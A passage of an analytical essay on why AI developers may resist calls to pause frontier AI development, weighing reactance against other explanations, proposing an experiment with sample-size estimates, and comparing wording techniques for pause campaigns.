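Altman and Musk both supported the essay that day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). In his reply, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had already supported being able to slow down, according to a comment on the July statement by his employee Stephanie Chan. He also wanted an organization to review models before their release.

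The executives had their own reasons to like the proposal. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* he welcomed Amodei's criticism of commercial incentives but questioned whether the industry should police itself. According to Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI was willing to accept evaluators voluntarily, so its resistance to a legal requirement looks like reactance. But a company would also prefer a voluntary promise because it can change the terms later.

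Amodei made more specific promises on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A company gives up more by delaying a model than by signing a statement, so the delay is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down, at least a little.

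The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a better figure than 50 for the reduced speed.

Amodei also proposed five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm.

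Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic adopted voluntarily. A company that mainly resented outside control would be more likely to want a short legal wait and a longer voluntary one that it could drop at any time. Competition is a better explanation for the difference, because a law would make Anthropic's rivals wait too. However, the proposal places little burden on Anthropic until Congress acts, and Amodei could still object to the law Congress writes.

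## Is the opposition reactance or something else?

A developer can oppose a pause without feeling reactance, because the arguments for it may seem weak. Money, pride in the work and fear of losing to a rival could also explain the opposition. Competition could likewise explain why Amodei wants a legal waiting period. No known experiment has compared these explanations in AI developers. Most of the evidence comes from the public and from other fields, but it suggests how an experiment on developers could distinguish several of them.

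### Why the label can beg the question

If a campaigner says that developers reject a pause because they hate being told what to do, the campaigner is assuming that the same arguments, put more gently, would have persuaded them. This takes for granted that the arguments are good, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The claim that developers oppose a pause out of reactance is also hard to disprove. If a developer replies angrily, the anger looks like reactance, but if the developer calmly replies that China would carry on, a campaigner can call that a rationalization. An explanation that fits both replies does little to explain either. Developers could likewise say that people support a pause because they are frightened or dislike rich companies. Neither explanation would show whether a pause is a good idea, since people can hold a correct belief for a bad reason.

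Fransen and colleagues distinguish people who are motivated to resist a message from people it fails to persuade. Those who resist don't want to be influenced and work to keep their present attitude, while the others may have read a badly designed message. Reactance is a kind of motivated resistance, but both groups would look the same in an opinion poll taken after a pause letter.

A person can also resent a letter and have a good objection to it. One way to tell how much the objection matters is to answer it. A developer who says that inspectors couldn't detect a secret training run should become less opposed if someone shows how they could. If the developer immediately finds another objection, and then another, the stated objections are probably not the main reason for the opposition.

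### Belrose's case against a pause

Some opposition to a pause doesn't depend on the tone of the calls for one. In an online debate in 2023, for example, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would harm alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Belrose argued, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they relied on theory, much of which turned out to be misleading. More recent progress had come from training real models with human feedback. Belrose expected alignment research to stall again if companies stopped building better models.

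Belrose also doubted that enough countries would join. A pause in only some of them would push the work to the others. And if the limits were later lifted, developers might catch up quickly, leaving society less time to adjust to each advance.

A worldwide pause worried Belrose even more, because a government strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if a global pause were successfully enforced, and the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at only 1–2%. Anyone who accepts those estimates should oppose a global pause, even if it is proposed politely.

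One critic in the debate called this a straw man. The critic wanted governments to first monitor computing power and clarify that existing laws apply to AI, then negotiate limits on dangerous systems. Under this plan, a pause would lead into those rules, so developers wouldn't return to unrestricted work when it ended. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that a global agreement will follow.

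The critic also asked what kind of enforcement Belrose had in mind, since an ordinary treaty with inspections is very different from a world body with its own military powers. Belrose accepted that a treaty might be enough but thought some form of global government would very likely be necessary. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what institutions enforcement would require. Someone who thinks inspections would work, as they do for some weapons treaties, has much less reason to fear tyranny.

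Another participant challenged the argument about research, saying that training a chatbot to behave nicely may not give it good goals and that the failure of older theories doesn't show that newer methods will succeed. Events since 2023 have also weakened this part of Belrose's case. In September 2026 Amodei argued that labs could now learn a lot from extra time with existing models. A pause on training larger models would leave those models available for study. The objections about tyranny and countries outside the pause remain, because they don't depend on how capable the models are.

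Belrose's critic noted that Belrose supported stronger international regulation, though not a halt to building large models. That would be a strange position for someone who simply resented limits. Still, the exchange can't rule out other motives. People use their estimates of the danger as reasons for or against a remedy, but their preferences may have influenced those estimates, making them lower if they dislike the remedy and higher if they like it.

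### Money and professional identity

Developers may oppose a pause for financial reasons. Those whose pay or shares depend on the company's growth could lose money, and those who leave in protest could lose their careers. An employer or a government could test this explanation against reactance. If a company promised full pay and the same shares throughout a pause, developers would lose little money but would still lose the choice of what to work on. If they were still angry, that would suggest a cause other than money.

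A finding that the best-paid developers object most would not clearly distinguish reactance from self-interest, because both could explain it. Reactance theory predicts stronger reactions from people who value a freedom more, and a highly paid job is one reason to value the freedom to develop AI.

People who oppose a pause out of financial interest can still be sincere. Fransen and colleagues describe a study of people who were strongly committed to Bill Clinton when they heard about his affair with Monica Lewinsky. They began to value honesty in a politician less, and intelligence and strong leadership more. A developer with a stake in AI might similarly give more weight to new medicines and less to the risk of losing control, and believe this was a fair judgment.

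Developers may also hear a call to stop as a judgment on their lives' work. Fransen and colleagues propose that people who are reluctant to change tend to strengthen their existing view, by thinking of more reasons for it or of other people who share it, rather than attack the message. Developers at a frontier lab work alongside people who share their view. Bengio's account of dismissing warnings about his own research fits this explanation.

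A protest by AI users shows how people can object to several kinds of loss at once. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 of their posts. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, about 27% described emotional attachment to it, and about 6% described both.

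Users also complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice, and Lai considers this a key reason why private disappointment turned into a campaign about users' rights. The complaint resembles reactance, but the study found associations, which can't establish causes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and someone who writes about losing a choice is already close to writing about rights. The users had also lost a product, whereas developers in a pause would lose part of their work. The study is more useful as a warning about method, because a researcher who counted only complaints about choice would have seen pure reactance, although more of the posts were about attachment.

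### Threats, costs and the fear of losing a race

Some developers may agree that a pause would be safer but refuse to pause first because they fear that a rival, perhaps a less careful one, would take the lead. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in disputes between countries, where a threatened country also has to consider what happens after it gives in.

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) note in *Coercion and Provocation* that threats often seem to strengthen a country's resolve, which they call provocation. A threat should weaken resolve, since it makes the consequences of refusing worse. The political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman argued in 2023 that reactance is one cause of such resistance. Dafoe and colleagues offer a different theory, based on reputation and honor, in which leaders might stand firm because giving in would make them look weak.

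Dafoe and colleagues also consider whether confounding explains part of the pattern, because something else could cause both the threat and the resolve. For example, a country might receive threats because it was already stubborn. Campaigners could make the same mistake if they sent their harshest letters to the labs most determined to continue, then concluded that the letters had caused that determination.

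The target also has to believe that giving in will end the matter. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a successful threat needs a believable promise of restraint toward those who comply. Because power makes the threat more believable but the promise less believable, powerful countries need a reputation for restraint. The article tests this with a survey experiment in which US citizens responded to an imaginary dispute with China.

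A developer may also oppose a six-month pause because they expect it to become permanent. Campaigners could reduce this worry by committing to a clear end date while keeping the same tone. If this increased the developer's support, they were probably weighing the pause's drawbacks. Reactance could still play some part, because a permanent pause threatens more freedom than a short one.

A researcher could better separate reactance from objections to lost time and money by comparing two six-month delays. Some developers would imagine that a chip shortage had delayed their next training run, and others that a campaign had forced their lab to wait. Both groups would imagine the same losses, so greater anger about the campaign would need another explanation, such as a threat to freedom or the fear that campaigners would ask for more next time. Telling both groups that no further delay would follow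 would help to distinguish those two explanations.

### Disliking the remedy and doubting the danger

People may also doubt that a problem is real because they dislike the remedy proposed for it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies, three on the environment and one on crime.

In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with the problem. Some were given a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, and others a policy that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology.

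Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that only 22% of the Republicans who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

The difference of 33 percentage points is large, but the samples were small. Duke Today describes three experiments with 120 to 188 participants each. If 120 people had split evenly between the two parties and the two policies, each policy group would have had only 30 Republicans, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 10 to 56 points. The direction of the effect would be fairly certain, but not its size.

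The crime experiment showed the same pattern on the opposite political side. Participants considered violent break-ins and a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. When the proposal was to loosen them, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happened.

This result helps distinguish solution aversion from reactance. A carbon tax restricts what people can do, so Republicans who doubted the temperature forecast might have been reacting to a threat to their freedom. But looser gun laws don't take a freedom away from people who favor gun control, so those people seem to have doubted the problem because they disliked the proposed solution.

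A more charitable explanation is that readers may treat the proposed remedy as evidence about the writer. If a warning comes with a policy that one political side already wanted, a skeptical reader might reasonably suspect that the writer exaggerated the problem to promote the policy. To check this, researchers would have to measure trust in the writer as well as belief in the danger.

In the *Controversy matters* experiment, participants read an op-ed by a fictional scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version gave only the evidence, another added a call for laws to warn the public, and a third added a call for laws that would regulate and mandate solutions. The evidence was the same in all three, so any difference in the scientist's credibility would have come from the recommendation.

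Other climate experiments have varied the proposed remedy, with disputed results. Dan Kahan of Yale and four colleagues studied 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, and reported that views of climate science became less polarized when people learned about geoengineering (deliberate interventions in the climate) as an addition to cutting emissions. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, rejected this conclusion because the study's text didn't match mainstream scientific opinion on geoengineering. That is a serious objection to using the text in a campaign but a weaker one to the psychological finding, because people can respond to a remedy even when the description of it is wrong.

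A later experiment with 2,509 Americans used a more balanced description of one such technique, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. People who read it became more concerned about global warming on average, though not when they also read about cutting emissions. They also became more likely to think that inaction would lead to risky, unproven technology. Their concern may therefore have grown because the remedy alarmed them, rather than because it made the problem easier to accept.

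For AI, solution aversion would mean that a developer decides AI isn't very dangerous because they dislike the idea of a pause. Some may do this, but Field and colleagues' interviews suggest that people who dislike a remedy don't always deny the problem.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, and several could be true of the same person. An experimenter can tell them apart more easily by changing one feature of a request at a time. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause.

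| Explanation | Wording becomes more forceful | A plan for all labs to stop replaces a demand on one | Colleagues ask instead of outsiders | The pause costs the reader more | The rule becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | More perceived threat and anger, less agreement | Little change, unless a pause now seems more likely | Probably less anger | More anger | Disputed |
| Reasoned disagreement | No change | More support if the plan answers the objection | More support if colleagues know more | No change | No change |
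| Money and career | No change | More support if rivals lose as much | No change | More opposition | Less lobbying, same private opinion |
| Professional identity | No change, unless the wording insults the work | Little change | Less defensiveness | More opposition if the cost is the work itself | Little change at first |
| Fear of losing the race | No change | Much more support | More support if they work at rival labs | Little change | More support if the rule binds rivals |
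| Solution aversion | No change | More belief in the danger if the plan is easier to accept | Little change | Less belief in the danger | More belief in the danger if people come to like the rule |

Only reactance predicts that more forceful wording will increase both perceived threat to freedom and anger when the proposed remedy and the evidence stay the same. Wording is therefore the best feature to vary when testing whether opposition is reactance. Ma and colleagues found that forceful wording had both effects in health research, but AI developers might respond to other things.

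Anger alone wouldn't be enough to show reactance, because the word "must" might also irritate a developer by making the writer seem careless or overconfident.

The other columns are harder to interpret. If developers prefer a request from colleagues, they may feel less pressure or think colleagues understand the subject better. If they prefer a coordinated plan, they may fear losing the race, have a reasoned objection to stopping alone, or find the danger easier to admit when offered an acceptable remedy.

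Reactance theory doesn't make a clear prediction about how people respond to a restriction that is certain. *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat (2026)*, a chapter in a psychology handbook, describes the traditional view that people may feel reactance both when a freedom is threatened and when it is eliminated. But Laurin and colleagues found that drivers accepted a restriction they thought was certain. A fall in resistance after a pause became law would therefore support Laurin's version of the theory more than Brehm's traditional one.

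According to the handbook chapter, people can feel reactance even over a freedom they don't particularly want, which suggests another test. Developers who already favor a pause agree with a pause letter, so weak arguments shouldn't bother them and they shouldn't feel solution aversion. If they feel more threatened and angry after reading "you must stop" than after reading "please consider stopping", reactance is the most likely reason.

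Reactance could be present even if wording made no difference, because a gentle request can also arouse it. In an experiment on giving advice, Zhou and colleagues found that people felt more threatened by a vague request for help when they thought the problem behind it was controllable, and then gave worse advice. A developer at a careful lab might resent even a polite letter about a race that other companies chose to start.

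### An experiment on AI developers

To test these predictions, researchers could recruit people who train or study frontier models and randomly assign them to five groups. Four groups would read a letter about AI risk, and the fifth would read nothing.

| | No plan | Coordinated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mild wording | "We ask you to consider a six-month pause" | The same request, with an explanation of how labs could check that everyone had stopped |
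| Forceful wording | "You must pause for six months. There is no alternative" | The same order, with the same explanation |

All four letters would name the same source, ask every lab to stop the same work for the same length of time, and describe the danger in identical words. The letters without a plan would include a neutral passage as long as the plan, so that the other letters didn't seem more thorough just because they were longer.

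Participants would then rate how much the letter threatened their freedom, how angry it made them and how dangerous they considered AI. They would also say whether they thought the plan could work and whether they supported a pause, and write down their thoughts. People coding those thoughts should count predictions such as "our competitors won't stop" separately from hostile comments. The group that read no letter would answer the questions about danger and support, which would show whether any letter had a boomerang effect.

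At the end, everyone would be invited to sign a real statement, for example one asking governments to fund ways of verifying a pause. Its wording would have to be the same for all five groups, so that the researchers compared only the letters. Signatures could be confidential, to protect people from their employers. Briscese and List planned a similar combination of survey answers and observed behavior for US state policymakers, another small professional group. They asked what the policymakers would prefer to fund and observed how the policymakers allocated a lottery prize.

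If forceful wording increased perceived threat and anger whether or not the letter contained a plan, that would be good evidence of reactance. If only the plan mattered, fear of losing the race or a reasoned objection would be more likely. If the plan also made people rate AI as more dangerous, solution aversion or Witte's fear control could be responsible. Researchers could distinguish those two only by using plans that looked equally workable but differed in how much developers disliked them, such as one run by labs and one run by a government.

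### How many developers would it take?

The sample size depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Scientists usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding an effect that really exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The two numbers in brackets come from the 5% and 80% targets, and *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Li and Shi's average correlation of .20 between forceful wording and reactance is equivalent to a *d* of 0.41. For that *d*, the formula gives about 94 people per group, or 95 with a small correction.

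Li and Shi's figures imply a much smaller effect on persuasion through anger, about .048, or a *d* of 0.097. Detecting it would take about 1,700 people per group. An effect about a quarter as large needs roughly 18 times as many people because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

The experiment would need 475 developers with 95 in each of its five groups, or 8,500 with 1,700 in each. The researchers could recruit fewer by combining groups. To study wording, they could compare everyone who read a forceful letter with everyone who read a mild one, whether or not the letter had a plan.

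| What the researchers want to detect | People needed across the four letter groups |
|---|---|
| Forceful wording increases reactance by 0.41 standard deviations | About 190 |
| A plan removes that increase completely | About 750 |
| A plan halves that increase | About 3,000 |
| Forceful wording reduces persuasion by 0.097 standard deviations | About 3,400 |

It is therefore much easier to find out whether orders annoy developers than whether a good plan makes the orders less annoying, because the second question requires comparing two uncertain differences.

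Signatures would be harder to study than feelings. If 10% of people signed after a mild letter and 5% after a forceful one, researchers would need about 430 people to read each letter to detect the difference. If the forceful letter reduced signatures only to 8%, they would need about 3,200 for each.

Researchers can recruit samples this large when they study the public. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions (2026)* tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 Americans. An equal split among the 17 interventions and a control group would put about 1,740 people in each, close to the number a test of persuasion needs.

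There may not be enough AI developers for the experiment. Trask's percentages for the July statement imply that LinkedIn listed about 25,000 employees, not all of them developers, at Anthropic, OpenAI and a third company, probably Google DeepMind. About one in seven of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey took part. At that rate, inviting all 25,000 people would produce about 3,500 replies, fewer than the roughly 4,200 needed when the group that reads nothing is included.

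Even if we surveyed every developer, each person could read only one version of the letter first, so we would still have to estimate how they would have reacted to the others. Someone might also post the forceful letter in a company chat, where people assigned to the mild one could read it, so the researchers would have to collect answers quickly.

Asking developers about a pause a few weeks beforehand would reduce the required sample. If those answers correlated at .8 with their later ones, adjusting for them would reduce it by 64%, from about 3,400 to about 1,200. But people who have recently stated an opinion may stick to it to appear consistent, which would hide some of the effect.

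A study could also include AI researchers at universities and smaller companies, who far outnumber those at the labs. Their answers could show whether forceful wording makes experts in general harder to persuade. But most of them have less to lose from a pause, so their answers couldn't replace answers from people at the labs.

An experiment with 475 lab employees would still be worth doing, provided that nobody overstated the result. If the estimated effect of forceful wording on support for a pause were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly –0.20 to 0.20 standard deviations, with about 190 people for each type of wording. The experiment couldn't rule out a loss of support twice as large as health research predicts.

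## Which wording lowers resistance, and what does it cost?

Campaigners have to decide how to address AI developers before any experiment has tested which wording lowers developers' resistance. Their best guidance comes from research on messages about flossing, drinking and recycling. Psychologists have tried about ten ways of making such messages less irritating, mostly on students and the general public. Several work, but most have also failed in at least one experiment, and a few would make a letter about AI less clear or less honest.

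### Mild wording and clear wording

The simplest technique is to replace commands with suggestions. Dillard and Shen's flossing experiment compared the forceful wording "because you have to" with the mild wording "you may want to try it today".

The drawback of mild wording is that readers may not realize what the writer wants. In *A case for directives*, Staunton, Alvaro and Rosenberg (2020) point out that someone speaking face to face can rephrase a request if the listener misunderstands it, but the writer of a public message may get only one chance. They also cite evidence that forceful messages arouse people more, which makes them more likely to act.

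A message can be direct without denying people a choice. Staunton and colleagues give the example of telling smokers that they are responsible for their own health but "really should quit". A letter to a developer could say: "Only you can decide whether to keep working on this model. We think you should stop." Staunton and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether messages that support people's autonomy work better with direct or mild language.

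Many of the forceful messages in these experiments did more than give an order. Some claimed the evidence was conclusive, or that any reasonable person would agree. *Don't Tread on Me* describes an experiment in which teenagers reported lower intentions to use cannabis after an ad that said "It's your health, your body, your brain" than after one that said "Only complete idiots would do drugs". The second ad was insulting as well as forceful, so the insult alone could explain the difference. A campaigner could probably avoid some of the anger by leaving out insults and exaggerated certainty, while still telling developers exactly what to stop.

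### Reminding readers that they can refuse

Another technique is to end the message with a reminder that the choice is the reader's. In 2007 Claude Miller and colleagues tested this with messages about exercise. Some people read an ending that included "The choice is yours. You're free to decide for yourself", and others read an unrelated ending. The reminder made the message seem less threatening and made people less angry. Elena Bessarabova and colleagues later found that reminders also improved attitudes and intentions after messages about recycling.

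Reminding readers that they are free to choose helps mainly after forceful wording, according to earlier research that Richards and colleagues summarize. After mild wording, the reminder can be useless or even harmful, perhaps because it suggests a threat that readers hadn't noticed. It can also fail if it is too short, although adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request has made people more likely to comply. Staunton and colleagues mention the more basic objection that the writer has to provoke readers before the reminder can calm them.

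A reminder that the reader is free to refuse would also fit badly in a letter that asks every lab to stop. Each lab wants to know that its rivals will stop too, and the reminder would give it a reason to doubt them. Developers might also find the reminder insincere if the same campaigners were lobbying for a law to make them stop. It would make more sense in a letter asking individual employees to sign a statement, since they really could refuse.

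### Choices, stories and messengers

Giving people several ways to comply can also reduce reactance. In a 2015 study by Lijiang Shen, messages about preventing cancer aroused less reactance when they offered a choice between sunscreen and protective clothing than when they offered only one. In an older experiment by Heilman and Garner, people with only one way to comply responded better to a promised reward than to a threatened punishment, but the difference shrank when they could choose among four ways. Sunscreen and clothing both protect the skin, but a developer's alternatives to stopping might reduce the danger much less than stopping would.

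Stories can make persuasion less obvious. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi compared a television drama and a news program about teenage pregnancy. Viewers of the drama noticed less persuasion, and among women it did more to increase intentions to have safe sex. A story may lower resistance even when it contains an order. Gardner and Leshner wrote a message about diabetes in which a daughter tells her father "You simply don't have a choice" because she wants him alive to walk her down the aisle. People who read stories like this felt less threatened than those who read ordinary advice, and were more willing to do what the message advised.

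Readers may miss the point of a story, but the writer can explain it. In one experiment, an explicit message after a television drama about drunk driving made the drama more persuasive without increasing reactance. Bengio likewise described how he had dismissed warnings about his own research, then made a direct request. Developers might find his story easier to accept than an accusation that they are in denial, but they might doubt that his experience was typical.

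People also tend to feel more threatened by messages from experts and authorities than by messages from people like themselves. In a 2003 study by Invernizzi and colleagues, smokers for whom smoking was an important part of their identity were less willing to quit if they read information attributed to a health institute rather than a neighborhood association. Health campaigners therefore often have to choose between an expert and a peer, but an AI developer's colleagues are both experts and peers.

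People may also resist a message less if it seems meant for someone else. William Crano and colleagues showed middle school students ads against inhaling solvents and similar products. Students who had used inhalants, or seemed likely to, preferred an ad addressed to parents over one addressed to students. Developers similarly see letters addressed to governments, including the July 2026 statement. But developers may feel more threatened by a letter asking a government to restrict them than by one asking them to restrict themselves.

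Stories and overheard messages both work partly by hiding the attempt to persuade. Using them would be risky for campaigners who want developers to trust them, because developers who noticed the technique might become more suspicious of the next message.

### Forewarning readers about their own anger

In a 2015 experiment, Adam Richards and John Banas warned students that they might feel the next message threatened their freedom to choose how to drink, but also told them that its facts were powerful and its advice made sense. These students showed less reactance to the message than students who read an unrelated introduction.

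In later experiments, a longer, more detailed warning increased reactance to a message about alcohol. A shorter one reduced reactance to a message about soft drinks, but only when the message was mild. Forewarning therefore seems to work best with mild wording, whereas a closing reminder works best with forceful wording, so there may be little point in using both in one letter.

Forewarning could easily offend developers. A letter that began "You may feel that we are threatening your freedom" would imply that their objections were emotional, even if they had good reasons.

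Campaigners can also direct people's reactance at someone else. The "Truth" campaign in Florida portrayed tobacco companies as manipulative, so that teenagers could assert their independence by not smoking. A campaigner could tell developers that competition already takes away time they need to test their models, and that a coordinated pause would restore it. This might appeal to the lab employees who complained that competition kept any company from slowing down alone. It would be less convincing to developers who like working fast.

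### Saying what to do instead of what to stop

Most calls for a pause tell developers what not to do. The psychologist Louisa Pavey and two colleagues ran five experiments comparing such instructions with advice about what people should do. In the first, 71 people imagined a doctor advising them on internet use. Some read that they "should" spend less than 45 hours a week online, and others that they "should not" spend more than 45. The limit was the same, but reactance averaged 3.63 out of 7 for "should" and 4.37 for "should not".

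In the second experiment, 111 students imagined advice about alcohol from a doctor and from a relative. They said they were less likely to follow advice worded as "should not" than as "should", and the gap was about twice as large for the doctor's advice.

The fourth experiment found the largest difference in reactance (4.47 compared with 3.11), but it has a serious flaw. Pavey's team asked people to name something they should or should not do for their health, then to imagine a doctor telling them to "carry out the action". Someone who had written "smoke" might therefore have imagined a doctor telling them to smoke. People in the "should not" group disagreed among themselves about whether the advice was legitimate much more than people in the "should" group did, which would make sense if some of them read the instruction that way.

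The last experiment, on red meat, also tested whether people become less defensive after affirming their values. Half of the 247 participants first wrote about the value that mattered most to them. Among the other half, "should not" again caused more reactance than "should" (3.91 compared with 3.35). Writing about their values removed this difference but didn't lower reactance overall, because average reactance fell for "should not" and rose for "should".

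Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that prohibitions annoy people more than equivalent advice does, although most participants were students and all of them responded to imagined advice. Prohibitions can also have an advantage. In a field experiment by Bergquist and Nilsson, people were more likely to notice signs saying "do not leave the lights on" than signs telling them to turn the lights off, although they found the prohibitions more demanding.

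A campaigner could replace "Stop training larger models for six months" with "Spend the next six months testing the models you have". The second version gives researchers something useful to do, but a large lab could follow it and keep training larger models. To rule this out, the campaigner would also have to say that training should stop.

### One demand in four versions

The table rewrites a demand to a researcher at a frontier lab in several ways.

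| Version | Text | What changed from the order | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt order | "You must stop training models more powerful than today's best. Any reasonable person can see that there is no alternative." | Nothing | None |
| Mild wording | "We think there are good reasons to stop training models more powerful than today's best. Please consider doing so." | The tone | Suggestions in place of commands |
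| Choice of actions | "For the next six months, please do at least one of these: stop training models more powerful than today's best, move to safety research, or press your company to give outside evaluators full access." | The tone and the request | Several ways to comply |
| Coordinated plan | "We ask all frontier labs to stop training models more powerful than today's best, starting once inspectors can check that every lab has stopped. Training would resume when independent evaluators agree that labs can detect deception by their models, or after a year at the latest." | The tone and the request | A remedy that readers can believe in, with a clear end |

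Only the mild version is meant to change the tone and nothing else, which is hard to do. Asking researchers to "consider" stopping also asks for less, because a researcher could think about it for a minute, decide against it and reasonably claim to have done what the letter asked. "Please stop training models more powerful than today's best" would be polite without making the request smaller.

The version that offers a choice asks for less than the order to stop. A researcher who moves to safety research may leave colleagues to finish the training run, and one who asks for outside evaluators doesn't have to stop anything. If everyone chose the easiest action, no lab would pause. To offer a choice without weakening the request, the campaigner would have to list different ways of stopping, such as canceling the next training run or using that run's computers for safety tests instead.

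The coordinated plan changes who would pause, when and for how long. It addresses two common objections, that rivals would carry on and that a pause would become permanent. But no one would have to pause until inspectors were ready, and a lab that opposed the plan could try to delay them. Some developers might also resent the plan more than the blunt order, because a workable plan makes a pause more likely.

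Ending with "the choice is yours" might soften the order but would probably add little to the mild version. It would contradict the coordinated plan, which depends on every lab taking part.

### Should campaigners worry about antagonizing developers?

Some people think any campaign to stop AI development, however politely worded, risks turning developers into opponents. Scott Alexander (2022), in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, compared AI safety to a world where environmentalists and oil companies all went to the same parties. The leading AI companies had well-funded safety teams with access to the latest models, and most other AI researchers were neutral or positive about safety. Alexander feared that if safety advocates tried to prevent AI research, researchers might see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, "as a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life".

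Alexander also thought a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those capable of feeling shame, which he thought at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety could take the lead. This objection would apply even if the campaign provoked no reactance and the companies agreed to stop.

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, made a similar argument in the 2023 debate in which Belrose opposed a pause. He hoped the AI safety community would know the most about the latest models, so that talented young researchers would want to join it. He feared it would become more like the environmental movement, reaching more people but alienating many of the most competent researchers. He said someone had called a friend of his who worked in machine learning "worse than Hitler".

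Ngo admitted exaggerating both futures and agreed that public campaigns for strong regulation could be valuable. One critic replied that the opposite story was just as plausible. Technical research might progress too slowly to prevent a disaster, while a mass movement might win new laws and a lot of money, as environmentalists had done for clean energy.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) questioned whether asking for caution is hostile at all. She pointed out that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and that many already considered AI a serious risk. She objected to calling a campaign for slower progress a betrayal of these researchers, because they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. If safety advocates feared how the labs would respond, she thought they should say "we might get punished". She also worried that talk of betrayal would teach researchers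 to see any request for caution as an attack.

Grace also disputed the idea that each side has to race because the other will. She illustrated this with a simple game that uses made-up numbers. A player who builds powerful AI loses 1 point. If anyone builds it, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10 points. If there is no disaster, a player who built it alone takes 10 points from the other.

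Building alone then has an expected value of –1 – 5 + 5 = –1, compared with 0 for each player if neither builds. If the other player builds, building too is worth –1 – 5 = –6, while holding back is worth –10. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does, and a credible agreement to stop would benefit both.

The result depends on how dangerous the players think AI is. If the chance of disaster is *p*, building alone is worth 9 – 20*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 45%. In this game, a developer who puts the risk at 5% would want to build even if the other side had stopped. Asking politely wouldn't change that calculation, but convincing the developer that the danger was greater might, as might a penalty for breaking an agreement.

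In his 2017 paper *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, distinguished two ways of getting AI researchers to build safer AI. Extrinsic measures, such as rules and financial incentives, influence researchers whether or not they care about safety, while intrinsic measures encourage them to care about it. Baum thought intrinsic measures were at least as important, partly because researchers' attitudes can determine whether rules succeed. He therefore wanted people who promote safe AI to study the social psychology of AI researchers.

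Campaigners can reply that developers aren't their main audience. Voters and governments can impose a pause even if developers object. One supporter of the 2023 letter said on a podcast that many people in AI safety had advised against it, and that following their advice would have been a huge mistake because the public was ready to hear the message.

Annoying developers matters less if campaigners can win without their support, and some developers might come to accept a law they couldn't avoid. But developers can lobby against a bill, and governments may need their expertise to write and enforce it. A campaign that angered developers and then failed to pass a law could leave campaigners with less influence inside the labs than before.

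A friendly approach has drawbacks too. Leahy and Gabe, who had discussed pauses with safety researchers, investors and politicians, criticized people who want progress toward AGI to stop but publicly support only milder policies so that others will take them seriously. If everyone does this, developers and politicians will underestimate how many people want a halt. Soares had a similar worry, that the 2026 statement played down the danger. Cooperating with the labs can also help them move faster. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the last decade, and helped the three leading companies pursue AGI "under the banner of safety".

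Compromise can also produce a request that few people really want. The organizers of the 2023 debate couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month pause, although many people had signed the open letter asking for it.

Later developments don't settle the dispute. A commenter on the 2023 letter predicted that some developers might rush harder if they thought the law would target them, but nobody has shown that they did. Many lab employees signed the July 2026 statement after three years of public campaigning, so the campaigns evidently didn't turn all developers against slowing down. More might have signed if the campaigns had been gentler, or fewer if no campaigns had drawn attention to the issue.

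### Harsh messages before moderate ones

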